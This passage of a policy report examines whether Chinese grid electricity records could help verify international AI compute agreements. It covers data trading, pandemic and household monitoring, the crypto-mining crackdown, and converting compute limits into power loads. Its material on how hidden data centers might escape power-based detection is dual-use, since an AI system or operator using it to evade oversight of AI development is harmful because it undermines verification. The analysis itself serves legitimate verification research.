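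A bank would want this data to check what borrowers tell it. If a manufacturer claims to be running at full capacity but is using a third of the electricity it used last year, the bank has reason to doubt the claim. Late payments may also appear in electricity bills before they appear in company accounts. The bank doesn't need the quarter-hour readings for either purpose. A report that a firm's consumption has fallen sharply would be enough, and nobody could reconstruct a load profile from it.

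Such a report has to concern a named firm to be useful for a particular loan. Zhou and colleagues describe no step at which the firm agrees, though there may have been one. The personal information law wouldn't normally require consent for a company's data, but the bank may well ask for it in the loan application, and an applicant that needs the money has little reason to refuse. For a business owned by one person, getting separate consent would be legally safer.

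State Grid's Beijing company joined the city's data exchange in April 2022 and helped set up a section for energy data. Later that year it made what Zhou and colleagues call the Chinese energy industry's first online data trade. The buyer, Beijing Shichuang, was the developer of an environmental technology park in Zhongguancun and wanted electricity data to help manage it. Such a developer might want data on its tenants as well as on the buildings it runs, which would raise the question of each tenant's consent.

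On 29 August 2024, Southern Grid placed 17 products on data exchanges in Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Guiyang and Hainan. They cover seven fields, including low-carbon development and city management. One product analyzes companies' behavior based on their electricity use, and governments can use it to track firms' development and plan policy. Because a government buyer is also a regulator, a firm may have more to fear from it than from a bank.

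In March 2024, State Grid's Zhejiang company completed the first sale of a product that estimates how suitable a customer's site is for battery storage. A battery saves money by charging when electricity is cheap and supplying the site when it is expensive. To estimate the saving, an analyst would need the customer's load profile, which shows when the customer uses power as well as how much. The company could do that calculation on its own computers and send the buyer only the result.

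The most relevant project for AI began in August 2026. Southern Grid's carbon services arm and Guangdong Telecom launched a system for measuring data centers' efficiency, according to Sxcoal's *China Southern Power Grid, Guangdong Telecom launch data center power-carbon metering project* (2026). It combines the grid company's consumption data with metering from inside the data centers and figures for regional carbon emissions. One result is power usage effectiveness (PUE):

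PUE = electricity used by the whole site ÷ electricity used by its computing equipment

If the grid company's meter shows an average of 100,000 kW and the meters inside show that the computing equipment takes 80,000 kW, the PUE is 1.25. The remaining 20,000 kW goes mostly to cooling and to losses in the power supply. The grid company can't calculate the PUE from its own meter alone, because it also needs the operator's data on how much power the computing equipment takes.

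The companies exchange this information through what Chinese policy calls a trusted data space, a shared system whose members use one another's data under agreed rules. In July 2025, Southern Grid won a place in the first national group of 63 pilot projects. Its project with Guangdong Telecom is evidence that a Chinese grid company can match its records to data centers and combine them with operators' internal metering when both sides want to. A verifier could reasonably ask for the same combined data.

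### How they set a price

Southern Grid adopted a trial method for pricing its data in March 2021. Zhou and colleagues call it the first in China's energy industry. The method starts from cost and takes account of the data's value and supply and demand. That year the company also adopted internal rules on data assets, which set out who has rights in its data. Such rules can settle disputes between Southern Grid's departments but can't determine its customers' rights.

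Wu, Chen and colleagues, in *Pricing Mechanism of Power Grid Data Asset*, give a formula that fits this description. They work at Southern Grid's energy research institute, but they offer the formula as an example and don't present it as the company's official method. The first step produces an estimate based on cost:

Pc = C × α × β × (1 + l) × (1 − r)

C is the cost of collecting the data, developing the product and bringing it to market. The other terms adjust that cost:

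- α, for quality, is the share of the data that passes checks for completeness, accuracy and validity.
- β, for circulation, depends on how much of the data the company classes as open or shared.
- l, for scarcity, is the company's share of all the data of that kind.
- r, for risk, is a score from experts for problems such as leaks, equipment failure or a change in policy.

In the second step, the seller compares the estimate with the market price. If the market price is at least 1.1 times the estimate, the seller charges the market price. Otherwise it charges the estimate.

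Suppose a product costs 1 million yuan, 95 percent of its data passes the checks, β is 1, the company holds 90 percent of the data of that kind, and experts put the risk at 0.1. The estimate is then

1,000,000 × 0.95 × 1 × 1.9 × 0.9 = 1,624,500 yuan

If similar products sell for 1.7 million yuan, the company charges its estimate of 1,624,500 yuan, because the market price is less than 5 percent higher. If they sell for 2 million, it charges 2 million. If they sell for 1 million, it still charges its estimate, because the formula never lowers the price to match the market.

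The scarcity term favors a monopoly. A grid company holds almost all the meter readings in its territory, so l is close to 1 and the price nearly doubles. The circulation term counts open and shared data but not data that the company keeps to itself, so for a product containing only unshared data, β and the price estimate would both be zero. The formula was presumably never meant for such data, but a large customer's load profile may well be unshared, so a verifier is unlikely to find it in a price list.

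State Grid's research institute has proposed its own pricing model in *Data Asset Pricing Model for Power Grid Corporations* (Xia, Zhang and Lu). The industry has not settled on one approach. *能源电力行业数据要素定价研究* (Yang Yuying and colleagues, 2026), a review with co-authors from the same institute, concludes that traditional pricing methods no longer work for data.

Whether the readings count as public or company data also affects their price. Data Twenty calls for government guidance on the price of public data and lets companies set prices for their own data. A 2025 notice by the NDRC and the National Data Administration, *关于建立公共数据资源授权运营价格形成机制的通知*, sets pricing rules for public data that authorities hand to an approved operator. The operator must supply the data free for public governance and public welfare, but may charge for commercial use. Officials cap the operator's total revenue, and the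 authority that supplied the data then sets a maximum fee for each product.

The notice went to central state companies as well as to ministries and provinces, so it may apply to some grid products. Company pricing seems to fit better when a grid company uses an exchange to sell a product based on its own readings, as Southern Grid did in 2024. In either case, cost is unlikely to decide whether a verifier gets a record, because the grid company already has the data and exporting a year of one site's readings takes little work.

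### Exchanges, revenue and foreign buyers

China has about 50 data exchanges. Local governments or the internet regulator approve them, and they check sellers, register products and settle payments. Companies can also trade directly with each other, which is quicker and more private but carries more legal risk. JETRO gives figures for five of the main exchanges:

| Exchange | Opened | Products | Total trade since opening | Figures as of |
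|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiyang | April 2015 | 2,126 | 4.947 billion yuan | August 2024 |
| Beijing | March 2021 | over 2,000 | 4.5 billion yuan | June 2024 |
| Shanghai | November 2021 | about 3,000 | 2.46 billion yuan | June 2024 |
| Shenzhen | December 2021 | 2,263 | 8.385 billion yuan | March 2024 |
| Guangzhou | September 2022 | over 1,400 | 2.5 billion yuan | December 2023 |

These totals cover every kind of data, from medical records to lorry movements, so the grid companies' earnings can't be worked out from them. Southern Grid's 17 products would make up less than 1 percent of the products on the four exchanges with comparable figures for that year, and a listed product may not have been sold.

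南网数字 (2026), the summary of the 2025 annual report of Southern Grid's listed digital subsidiary, describes the company's main business as designing and building digital systems for clients in electricity and other industries. The company's income therefore comes largely from technology work and would be a poor measure of revenue from customers' readings.

The buyers that Zhou and colleagues name are all Chinese. JETRO's survey suggests why foreign companies might hesitate to buy. In it, JETRO warns Japanese firms that they may be unable to tell whether a seller obtained its data lawfully, that sellers have no common standard for setting prices, and that Japanese computer systems may not work with Chinese privacy technology. Companies that want restricted public data must apply for it and show adequate security, good credit and an acceptable use. JETRO advises starting with small pilot projects.

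A foreign verifier that tried to buy its evidence would face the same obstacles and would probably get the wrong kind of evidence. An exchange could sell it an assessment of a firm's electricity use, but the seller would have chosen the inputs and the method. A bank can accept this because it has many other pieces of evidence and the grid company has no obvious reason to mislead it. A verifier would need the readings behind the assessment, provided under an agreement between governments rather than a sales contract.

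### China National Data Group

The central government has also created a company to expand the use of data across the economy. China National Data Group opened on 20 October 2026 in Xiongan, the new city south of Beijing, and became the 100th state company under direct central administration, according to Xinhua's *China establishes data-focused new central SOE to unlock data value* (2026). It will offer data services, help industries organize their data and prepare datasets for training AI. Analysts expect it to address the barriers that keep data scattered among government departments and companies.

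Xinhua doesn't mention electricity or the grid companies in its account of the group's duties. The group could plausibly become a customer of the grid companies, or sell products that combine electricity data with tax or transport records. It is less likely to take over the meter readings, because the grid companies need them every day and already sell products based on them.

The group is also a central state company of the same rank as State Grid, and nothing announced so far gives it authority over State Grid's databases. If Beijing told the grid companies to give the group facility-level records, a verifier would have a second set to compare with the grid companies' own. The comparison could expose careless editing, but both sets would come from the same meters, and both custodians would answer to the same government.

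## How authorities have used the data to monitor households and firms

In February 2020, officials across China wanted to know which businesses had reopened after the first Covid-19 lockdowns. The grid companies could use electricity records to tell them within a day, firm by firm, without sending anyone to look. Officials and grid staff have since used such records to check on elderly people, monitor factory pollution controls, and detect illegal moped charging and cryptocurrency mining.

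### The return-to-work index

Businesses in Zhejiang began reopening on 10 February 2020, and State Grid's provincial company used their electricity consumption to build an index of their recovery. *电力大数据产业发展正提速* (2020), an article in the China Electrotechnical Society's newsletter, describes the index as the first of its kind in China. The company compared each firm's consumption that day with its past consumption, then combined the results by city, county and industry, covering ten industries.

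According to EHangzhou's *Tech shines amid COVID-19 outbreak* (2020), staff in Hangzhou were checking the index by 15 February, and it gave government departments data to verify that firms had returned to full production. Xinmin (2020) reported that 24,888 of the province's larger industrial firms, more than half of the total, had reopened by 17 February. That count depends on what officials accept as reopening. A factory with a permit and a dozen workers might qualify, but officials could see from its electricity use how little it was producing.

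A patent, State Grid Zhejiang Electric Power's *A method for monitoring the degree of resumption of work and production* (2020), sets out one way to do the calculation. The company collects several years of electricity data and sorts firms into groups. It picks some firms as the centers of these groups and assigns every other firm to the center it most resembles. The company then treats each group as an industry and calculates how far it has recovered:

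completion ratio = current electricity use ÷ average use at full capacity in past years

This grouping could help a verifier because it might place a misfiled data center with other data centers, depending on which characteristics the company compared.

The same ratio works for a single firm. Suppose a group has three customers:

| Customer | Normal use (kWh a day) | Current use (kWh a day) | Ratio |
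|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture factory | 10,000 | 6,000 | 0.60 |
| Textile mill | 40,000 | 8,000 | 0.20 |
| Packaging plant | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| All three | 52,000 | 15,000 | 0.29 |

If officials count a firm as reopened once it reaches half its normal electricity use, two of the three firms, or 67 percent, have reopened. If the threshold is 60 percent, only the furniture factory has. Together, the three firms are using only 29 percent of their normal electricity, because the textile mill is much larger than the others. The newsletter doesn't include a threshold for Zhejiang's index, and without one a reopening rate is hard to interpret.

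The patent also covers forecasting. If the group's use rises by 3,700 kWh a day, it will make up the missing 37,000 kWh in ten days.

Electricity use can misrepresent production. A cold store uses a lot of power whether or not anyone is at work, and a firm under pressure to reopen could raise its ratio by leaving machines and air conditioning on in an empty building. A simple comparison of two periods can also mislead because weather and production schedules change. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2021) warned of this problem with Zhejiang's index in *Inferring Economic Condition Uncertainty from Electricity Big Data*.

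Shi and colleagues, one of whom worked for State Grid's Shanghai company, tried to separate ordinary fluctuations from real trouble. They had the daily consumption of 18,348 large Shanghai firms from November 2018 to May 2020. They compared each firm's seven-day average with the same point a year earlier, counting days from the lunar New Year. Their method, a hidden Markov model, assumes that a firm is always in one of two states, normal or recession, which nobody can observe directly. It estimates the probability of recession from the change in the firm's consumption. The researchers then averaged the probabilities, giving more weight to firms that use more electricity:

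index = sum of (each firm's use × its probability of recession) ÷ total use

If one firm uses 10,000 kWh and has a probability of 0.2, and another uses 30,000 kWh and has a probability of 0.8, the index is 26,000 ÷ 40,000 = 0.65.

Shanghai's index peaked on 18 February 2020 and took about 20 days to return to its earlier average. That average was around 43 percent, even though Shi and colleagues describe the earlier period as very stable. An index with such a high baseline can still track changes across a city, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a single firm, because the model evidently gave many healthy firms a substantial chance of being in trouble.

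The researchers also filled gaps in the data and replaced outliers with a 14-day average. They defined an outlier as a value more than two standard deviations from the mean of a 15-day window. Replacing outliers is reasonable for an economic index, but it could erase a two-day surge or shutdown at one site.

State Grid's Shanghai company used a simpler method during the outbreak itself. It looked at the daily electricity use of more than 32,000 firms with high-voltage connections and judged that over 60 percent were back at work on 15 February, according to Shine's *State Grid ready to deliver power as companies return to work*. That day was a Saturday, which may have lowered the figure. The rate was above 85 percent at several industrial parks.

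A senior Shanghai Party official responsible for the economy visited State Grid on 25 February to check electricity use after the reopening, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Lu Xiaochun, Secretary of CPC Shanghai Municipal Working Committee* (2020). The commission also published reopening rates of more than 90 percent for several parks, noting that the rates were based on power consumption.

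State Grid also gave outside researchers records of individual sites. Yang, Yang and colleagues used 76 million records from 11,464 organizations in Hangzhou for *Unfolding and Modeling the Recovery Process after COVID Lockdowns*. That is about 6,600 records each, which would take 18 years to collect at one a day, so many organizations probably had several meters or several readings a day. The paper's maps show each organization's weekly consumption as a point in the city.

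Yang and colleagues built their own recovery index from the change in weekly electricity use since the previous year, adjusted for weather, growth and lunar holidays. The average fell to 0.589 early in the outbreak and returned to 1.00 by 7 April. They call the low point a 41.1 percent decline in the overall economy, but this is an overstatement because electricity use is only a proxy for output. They also matched sudden changes in the index to government policies. Spending vouchers, for example, gave restaurants a boost that soon faded.

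Grid companies continued this tracking after the first outbreak. When Shanghai emerged from its 2022 lockdown, State Grid said larger industrial firms were using 83 percent as much electricity as a year earlier, China Services Info reported. In February 2024, State Grid's Tianjin company tracked more than 6,000 firms as they returned from the Spring Festival holiday. It said publicly that the Japanese tire maker Bridgestone and the carmaker Great Wall Motor were using more electricity than before the holiday, according to Xinhua Silk Road. State Grid had therefore disclosed information, though vague, about a named foreign company's electricity use.

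### Households

Jiangsu's version of the pandemic tracking also covered homes. State Grid's provincial company compiled the daily electricity use of 5.12 million firms and 37.76 million households into indicators and charts, which it updated every day. Officials and firms could view these online, according to their permissions. The company's marketing director, Li Yaohong, said in the newsletter that the household data helped control the epidemic by letting the government follow people's movements within an area.

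A flat's electricity use falls to little more than the refrigerator's when its residents leave, and rises again when they return. If use falls to that level in 300 of a compound's 1,000 flats before a holiday and recovers in 200 of them the week after, about 100 households are probably still away. An official can learn this without knowing which flats are empty, although the company's records would identify them.

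Electricity meters are badly suited to enforcing a quarantine because they can't show whether a particular person has gone out. A visitor or a heater on a timer could be using the electricity. Some Shanghai neighborhoods instead used magnetic door sensors to supervise people returning from overseas, according to Shine's *Smart chip safeguards elderly living alone*. The same sensors alert staff if an elderly resident hasn't opened the door for several days.

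In 2019, State Grid Hangzhou Power Supply Company began monitoring electricity use to help care for elderly people who live alone. By March 2022, the service covered more than 2,000 homes, using their existing meters, and had spread to other provinces, according to the company's press release *Communities Have Equipped “Eyes of the Electric Data”* (2022). The company promoted the service as especially useful during the epidemic.

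In a Chinese patent application, Zhao, Zuo and colleagues start from a community's list of elderly people living alone and then collect their daily electricity use. The grid company can't tell from a meter who lives alone, so the monitoring combines its consumption data with local officials' knowledge of residents.

State Grid's Zhejiang company runs a similar service that raises an alert when electricity use surges abnormally or stays at zero for a long time. A company employee then visits the home. The service covers more than 85 percent of elderly people living alone, according to CRI Online's *State Grid Zhejiang Electric Power Takes Multiple Measures to Explore New Paths* (2025), which describes a pilot in the city of Cixi.

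Zero electricity use is a late warning that a resident may need help, because a home with a working refrigerator always uses some power. Water use is easier to interpret. In Shanghai's Changning district, a chip on the water meter sends an alert if the meter stops for 12 hours, and prompts a visit if the resident uses less than 10 liters in that time. To react as quickly, an electricity system has to learn each resident's habits, such as when they usually turn on the kettle, and detect when those habits change.

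Either kind of system will raise false alarms when people go away. If each of 2,000 residents left home unannounced for a day every two months, staff would get about 33 false alarms a day. They might accept that many to find somebody who has fallen. Neither Hangzhou nor Cixi gives a false alarm rate.

The Cixi pilot also looks for people who charge electric mopeds indoors, which can cause fires. On 5 August 2025, a State Grid employee received a message on his phone naming the community, building and flat of a suspected case. He and his colleagues found a moped charging from an extension cord in the corridor of a rental building. They put up safety reminders and had the user stop charging. The meter had evidently shown which flat was supplying the electricity, although the moped was outside it.

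The system issued more than 370 such warnings in six months. Over the same period, grid staff worked with communities, property managers and the fire service to remove 423 hazards, and the share of problems they fixed rose from 62 to 95 percent. CRI Online calls the detections accurate but doesn't give the number of visits that found nothing. If all 423 hazards came from the 370 or so warnings, some visits must have found more than one.

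Other researchers have looked for a crime in household data. In *基于居民用户用电行为分析的室内大麻种植检测* (2022), Mao, Chen and colleagues, some of them at State Grid companies, proposed a way to detect indoor cannabis growing, which takes a lot of electricity on a regular schedule. They simulated a grower's consumption in a laboratory and compared it with ordinary households'. Their main measure is relative entropy, which expresses how far one distribution is from another:

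D = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the suspect home's power variation at a given frequency, such as once a day, and qᵢ is the share in a normal home. If a normal home's variation splits evenly between slow and fast changes, and the suspect home's splits 90 to 10, D is about 0.37. If the two splits were identical, D would be zero.

Mao and colleagues tested the method on household data from Ireland and found that it could identify normal households and rule them out. This result suggests the method is useful for shortening a list of suspects, but is weaker evidence that it would catch a real grower. The work is a research proposal, not a police operation.

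Data detailed enough to show that a moped is charging can also show when residents sleep, go out or have guests. The Hangzhou company describes its monitoring as a service to elderly people and cites the approval of community staff, but neither its press release nor CRI Online mentions asking residents for consent. Many elderly people may have agreed to the monitoring, or their children may have asked for it, but a tenant who charges a moped indoors is unlikely to have agreed to it.

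The Personal Information Protection Law took effect only in November 2021, after authorities first used electricity data during the pandemic. It allows an organization to process personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or property. This exception might justify a visit to a woman who has used no electricity for two days, but it less clearly justifies the months of routine monitoring beforehand.

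### Factories and their pollution controls

In April 2020, State Grid's Zhejiang company and Hangzhou's environmental protection agency began testing a system to catch factories that run their production lines without their pollution controls. Each firm installs one monitoring device on its polluting equipment and another on the equipment that treats the pollution. The system compares their electricity use in real time and warns the environmental authorities and the firm when one clearly rises as the other falls, according to Xinhua's *Big data system to monitor electricity use by pollution-related equipment* (2020).

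If a paint line draws 100, 200, 300 and 400 kW in four successive hours while its filters draw 40, 30, 20 and 10 kW, the correlation between the two loads is −1, the lowest possible value. This suggests that somebody is turning the filters down as production increases. The cause could also be a fault, which the firm has a chance to repair because it gets the warning too.

A factory that never switched its filters on would escape this test. Correlation measures how two loads vary together, and a load that stays at zero doesn't vary. The system would need a second rule to catch such a factory, such as an alert whenever the production line is running and the filters draw no power.

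By the end of June, 111 firms in Hangzhou's Fuyang district had sent in more than 1.3 million readings. Xinhua did not report the number of violations, so its report doesn't show how often the warnings were right.

The trial required extra devices because the billing meter records only the site's total. If the total drops by 30 kW, the firm may have switched off its filters or its lights. A verifier could point to Hangzhou as a precedent for asking a data center's owner to install meters inside.

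Researchers have tried to get more information from the main meter alone. Qin, He and Huang (2019) developed a method for recognizing a factory's working state from its power consumption in *Neural networks-based factory power consumption state recognition*. They note this is complicated because factories make different things and run in different ways. Inspectors could use such a method to look for unlicensed workshops or for plants that keep working through an ordered shutdown, but a published method is much weaker evidence of actual use than a list of workshops that inspectors found and closed.

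### Customers who break their supply terms

Grid companies also search their records for their own purposes, to find customers who steal electricity or use it in ways their contracts don't allow. This is closer to a verifier's work than compiling the pandemic indexes was, because the company checks whether a customer's load profile fits their declared use.

Employees of State Grid's Putian company, in Fujian province, looked for abnormal electricity use at vehicle charging points. *Research on the identification of abnormal electricity consumption behavior of charging piles* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how they took 96 readings a day from each charging point, grouped the load profiles by shape and compared them with a standard profile. They treated customers as suspect if their profiles didn't look like vehicle charging.

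Real charging can look abnormal too, because a vehicle charges quickly at first and then slowly. To avoid accusing honest customers, Wei and colleagues added a second test that calculates the slopes between readings and counts how often they change. They report finding charging points with abnormal use. Authorities could use the same two steps to check whether a declared data center's load profile fits its owner's description, although many other kinds of site also have a steady load.

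Three employees of State Grid's company in Shanghai's Qingpu district used neural networks to classify customers as normal or abnormal based on their consumption over time and the type of electricity they use (Zheng, Ma and Huang, 2025, *Research on Abnormal Power User Identification Model*).

A search across a whole province can flag more customers than inspectors can visit, even if it makes few mistakes. If a method wrongly flagged one in a thousand of Zhejiang's 22 million customers, inspectors would have 22,000 needless visits to make. *Identification of Abnormal Power Consumption Behavior* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) ranks customers from most to least abnormal, so that inspectors can start at the top and stop when they no longer find anything. A verifier looking for undeclared data centers would have a much shorter list, because it could leave out every customer below a certain size.

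### The campaign against cryptocurrency mining

China's campaign against cryptocurrency mining is the closest precedent for finding computing sites that their owners want to hide. Miners run specialized computers day and night to do calculations that confirm transactions, and receive new coins in return. Like AI data centers, mining sites are buildings full of computers that use large amounts of electricity.

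Chinese authorities cracked down on cryptocurrency mining partly because they had concluded that a jump in server farms' electricity use was a major reason for rising coal demand in some areas, according to Fortune's *What helped spur China’s crypto crackdown?* (2021). Officials could work this out from regional totals, but they had to find each site to close it.

Inner Mongolia's regional planning agency set up telephone numbers and email addresses for the public to report cryptocurrency miners, the South China Morning Post reported. It named four targets, including miners who posed as data centers to get cheaper power and land and lower taxes. The grid companies had consumption records for any such site that bought its electricity from them, but a neighbor or former employee might know what the computers were doing, which the records alone might not have shown.

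The NDRC and ten other central bodies extended the campaign nationwide in September 2021. They told local governments to search data industry parks and high-tech zones for miners and to make sure nobody supplied mining sites with power illegally. The NDRC also asked local officials to investigate abnormal electricity use.

The best-documented searches, however, started from internet traffic. Miners usually connect to a mining pool, an online service that combines their computing power and divides the coins among them. The connection reveals an internet address, which investigators can trace to a physical location and then to an electricity account. Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021) describes this method and its results in two provinces.

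In Jiangsu, the communications authorities found about 4,500 internet addresses linked to illegal mining, a fifth of them at public institutions. The miners were using 260,000 kWh a day, about 0.01 percent of the province's electricity. Their average load was about 10,800 kW, roughly a tenth of that of the 100,000 kW data center in the earlier examples.

The load averages about 2.4 kW for each of the 4,500 addresses, as much as an electric kettle uses. Even if the consumption figure covered only the 900 or so addresses at public institutions, the average would be 12 kW. No one could pick out loads that small from the total consumption of a university or a government office, so the authorities must have relied mainly on the internet addresses. Electricity records could then help identify the customer.

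Zhejiang listed 184 addresses suspected of mining with public resources and published photos of seized equipment. Neither province said how many of its suspects turned out to be miners. Some probably weren't mining, or didn't know they were. Guangdong University of Technology's guide to finding miners, *虚拟货币“挖矿”排查及防范方法*, distinguishes people who choose to mine from those whose computers have malware that mines for somebody else, but both would show up as connections to a mining pool.

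According to The Block, some small miners said their internet providers had phoned them about suspected mining and then sent staff to inspect. Miners also began advising one another to use virtual private networks, which conceal where a user's traffic is going. These networks do not reduce a site's electricity use, so meter readings could still reveal mining, especially at larger sites.

An AI data center offers investigators fewer such clues because it doesn't need to join a public pool and its computers can work together inside one building. A search for undeclared AI sites would therefore have to rely more on electricity records than the searches in Jiangsu and Zhejiang did.

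Grid companies also helped enforce the mining ban. Hashrate Index's *Chinese Officials Make New Efforts to Shut Down Bitcoin Miners* reports that State Grid issued a reminder about the ban. It also describes an unconfirmed notice instructing power operators in Sichuan to reinspect power stations, especially where miners hadn't moved their machines after the previous inspection. Inspecting the stations makes sense if miners were bypassing the public grid's meters and taking electricity directly from a hydroelectric plant.

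In November 2021, an NDRC spokeswoman said the government would check whether schools, hospitals and other institutions with subsidized electricity were mining cryptocurrency, and would charge offenders a higher price, Fortune (2021) reported. The government also targeted state-owned companies. Around the same time, the Party expelled Xiao Yi, a former senior official in Jiangxi province, after anti-corruption investigators found that he had introduced and supported mining projects, according to Forkast. Support from an official of that rank could have deterred people from questioning a mining site, even if it had appeared in the grid company's records for years.

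The campaign initially cut China's share of worldwide Bitcoin mining to zero, according to industry figures. Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* reports that the share was back to 14 percent by the end of October 2025, the third largest of any country, although the ban was still in force. It also cites another estimate of 15 to 20 percent.

This is a lot of electricity to overlook. Cambridge University's index put Bitcoin's worldwide consumption in 2022 at 95.5 billion kWh. Fourteen percent of that is about 13 billion kWh a year, a steady load of roughly 1.5 million kW, which equals fifteen of the 100,000 kW data centers. Some miners may generate their own power or buy it directly from a plant, but it is unlikely that all of them do.

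Reuters found more ordinary reasons for the return of mining. Xinjiang has electricity that it can't send to other regions, and one miner there said that new projects were under construction. Some local governments short of money had also built too many data centers, which left them with spare power and computing capacity. Officials there have little reason to search the grid company's records for miners who help pay for that surplus.

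The campaign gives a foreign verifier good evidence that Chinese authorities can trace thousands of suspected computing sites to their users when Beijing demands it, even when some of those users are state bodies. But in each case a higher authority was investigating people below it, and the rebound suggests that enforcement depends heavily on that authority's continued interest. None of the targets was a project that the central government wanted to keep hidden.

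## What a facility's electricity record shows about AI computing, and what it misses

An AI data center uses a lot of electricity at all hours, so the grid company's record of that use shows that a large site exists, roughly how much equipment it could run and when its owner expanded it. The record is much weaker evidence of what the computers are doing. State Grid and Southern Grid also lack records of electricity that a site gets from another supplier.

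### Power monitoring in proposals for AI agreements

Several groups have drafted international agreements on AI or ways to verify compliance with them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight of these proposals. Five include monitoring power consumption to find hidden computing capacity, and six include satellite surveillance.

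Power monitoring involves searching a utility's records for customers with a high, continuous load that varies little between day and night. A foreign government needs the utility's cooperation to do this, whereas it can take satellite images without permission. In China the utility is a state company, so the foreign government in effect needs the cooperation of the government it is inspecting.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge only whether each method is technically feasible. They don't assess legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. For a request to State Grid, these are probably harder problems than the technical ones.

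In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, one of the five proposals, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking AI chips from the factory to searching for secret data centers, partly because several sites can train the same AI model together (distributed training). In their example, a site that could take part has 5,000 chips. It would draw about 5,000 kW, a twentieth of the load of the 100,000 kW data center in the earlier examples.

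### From chips to kilowatts

Researchers often measure AI computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, or 1 kilowatt each.

This agrees with the ratings of real servers. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) used servers with four H100s and a maximum rating of 3,520 watts, or 880 watts per H100. If the site's PUE is 1.25, cooling and other losses raise this to 1,100 watts per H100.

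An H100 can carry out about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in AI training. We can therefore convert proposed limits on computing capacity into electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten list limits from three proposals, by Scher and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre:

| Proposed limit | H100-equivalents | Steady load | Use in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: monitoring above 16 H100s | 16 | 16 kW | 140,000 kWh |
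| Miotti and colleagues: license above 10¹⁷ operations a second | 100 | 100 kW | 876,000 kWh |
| Aguirre: license above 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 1,000 kW | 8.76 million kWh |
| Miotti and colleagues: ban above 10¹⁹ | 10,000 | 10,000 kW | 87.6 million kWh |
| Aguirre: ban above 10²⁰ | 100,000 | 100,000 kW | 876 million kWh |

Electricity records could help enforce the two bans, but they would be almost useless for finding a site at the lowest limit, which draws only about as much power as seven electric kettles.

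Other proposed limits apply to the total computation in a training run. An H100 working at full speed for an hour carries out 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations and uses about 1 kWh, so

maximum number of operations ≈ kWh used × 3.6 × 10¹⁸

In a year, the 100,000 kW data center could carry out about 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations. Aguirre and Miotti et al. would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations. Such a run would take at least 278 million kWh on H100s. If the site had used only 100 million kWh since it opened, the verifier could be fairly confident that it hadn't completed such a run on its own.

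Scher and colleagues would set the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, which takes 278,000 kWh. A 100 kW site uses that much in less than four months. These figures are rough because chips run below full speed in real training and newer chips do more computation per kilowatt-hour. The verifier would therefore also need to know which chips the site has.

Estimating the number of chips from power use is even less reliable. Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, studied 155,410 AI chips at the Chinese technology company Alibaba and estimated their average power at 55.8 megawatts, including cooling and supporting equipment, or 0.36 kilowatts per chip. Someone who assumed 1 kilowatt per chip would estimate that there were only about 56,000 chips. The fleet includes several models of chip, and many run well below full load.

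### Why totals don't reveal a site

The 100,000 kW data center would account for only 0.013 percent of State Grid's 2025 sales, so it would be as hard to find there as in national consumption. State Grid rounds its sales figure to the nearest 10 billion kWh, which is more than eleven such data centers use in a year.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which attributes 1.12 million AI chips to China without tracing them to a particular company. At 1 kW each, these chips would use about 9.8 billion kWh a year, less than 0.1 percent of China's electricity consumption.

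### Customers with similar loads

With the grid company's customer records, a verifier could easily list every load above 10,000 kW, but the list would include many sites unrelated to AI. Koopmanschap and Barten mention metal smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital and university campuses. They also cite an American government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, averaging 75 megawatts each. China had to separate miners from ordinary data centers in its own campaign against cryptocurrency mining.

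At 1,000 kW, the list would also include hotels, large supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses. At 100 kW, the United States alone has millions of comparable customers, and Koopmanschap and Barten see nothing in the power use that would distinguish an AI site from them.

The number of data centers is also uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10,000 kW worldwide. This estimate probably misses some in China.

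The grid company's customer file could narrow the search because it lists the customer's industry and address. A verifier could set aside smelters and hospitals it can confirm from other sources, then ask about the remaining sites. This would work better for a 100,000 kW load than for a 1,000 kW load because fewer sites draw the larger amount.

Searching only for very flat loads could miss real data centers. Engineers measure flatness with the load factor:

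load factor = average power ÷ peak power

A perfectly steady site has a load factor of 100 percent. *Powering the Future of AI* (2026) uses half-hourly data from 87 British data centers between 2023 and July 2025. The profile for those with high-voltage connections had a load factor above 67 percent. Very large data centers in Texas varied more by day and season, with a load factor above 52 percent. The British data covers data centers in general, so AI sites may be steadier. Even so, a verifier that discarded every site below 90 percent would run a considerable risk of missing AI sites.

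### Telling training from serving users

Training creates or improves an AI model by running it repeatedly on large amounts of data. Inference is the use of a finished model, for example to answer a customer's question. Many proposed agreements restrict large training runs but allow inference, so a verifier would want to know which one a site is doing.

In theory, AI training and inference have different load profiles. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for days or months and resembles a steady industrial load in hourly data, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). Demand for inference follows users' daily and weekly habits.

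*Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) gives load factors of 98.7 percent for training and 92.3 percent for inference on representative days. A training site and an inference site that both peaked at 100,000 kW would therefore average 98,700 and 92,300 kW. But both figures come from artificial load profiles, so the gap between them depends on the assumptions put into the tool that generated the profiles.

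Vercellino and colleagues found a much smaller difference. They measured the power of H100 servers ten times a second during training, inference and fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a particular task. They then used the measurements to simulate a year at two sites: a 10-megawatt one for training and fine-tuning, and a 1-megawatt one for inference. Their results give these load factors:

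| Average share of servers in use | Training and fine-tuning | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 39% | 56% |
| 40% | 49% | 49% |
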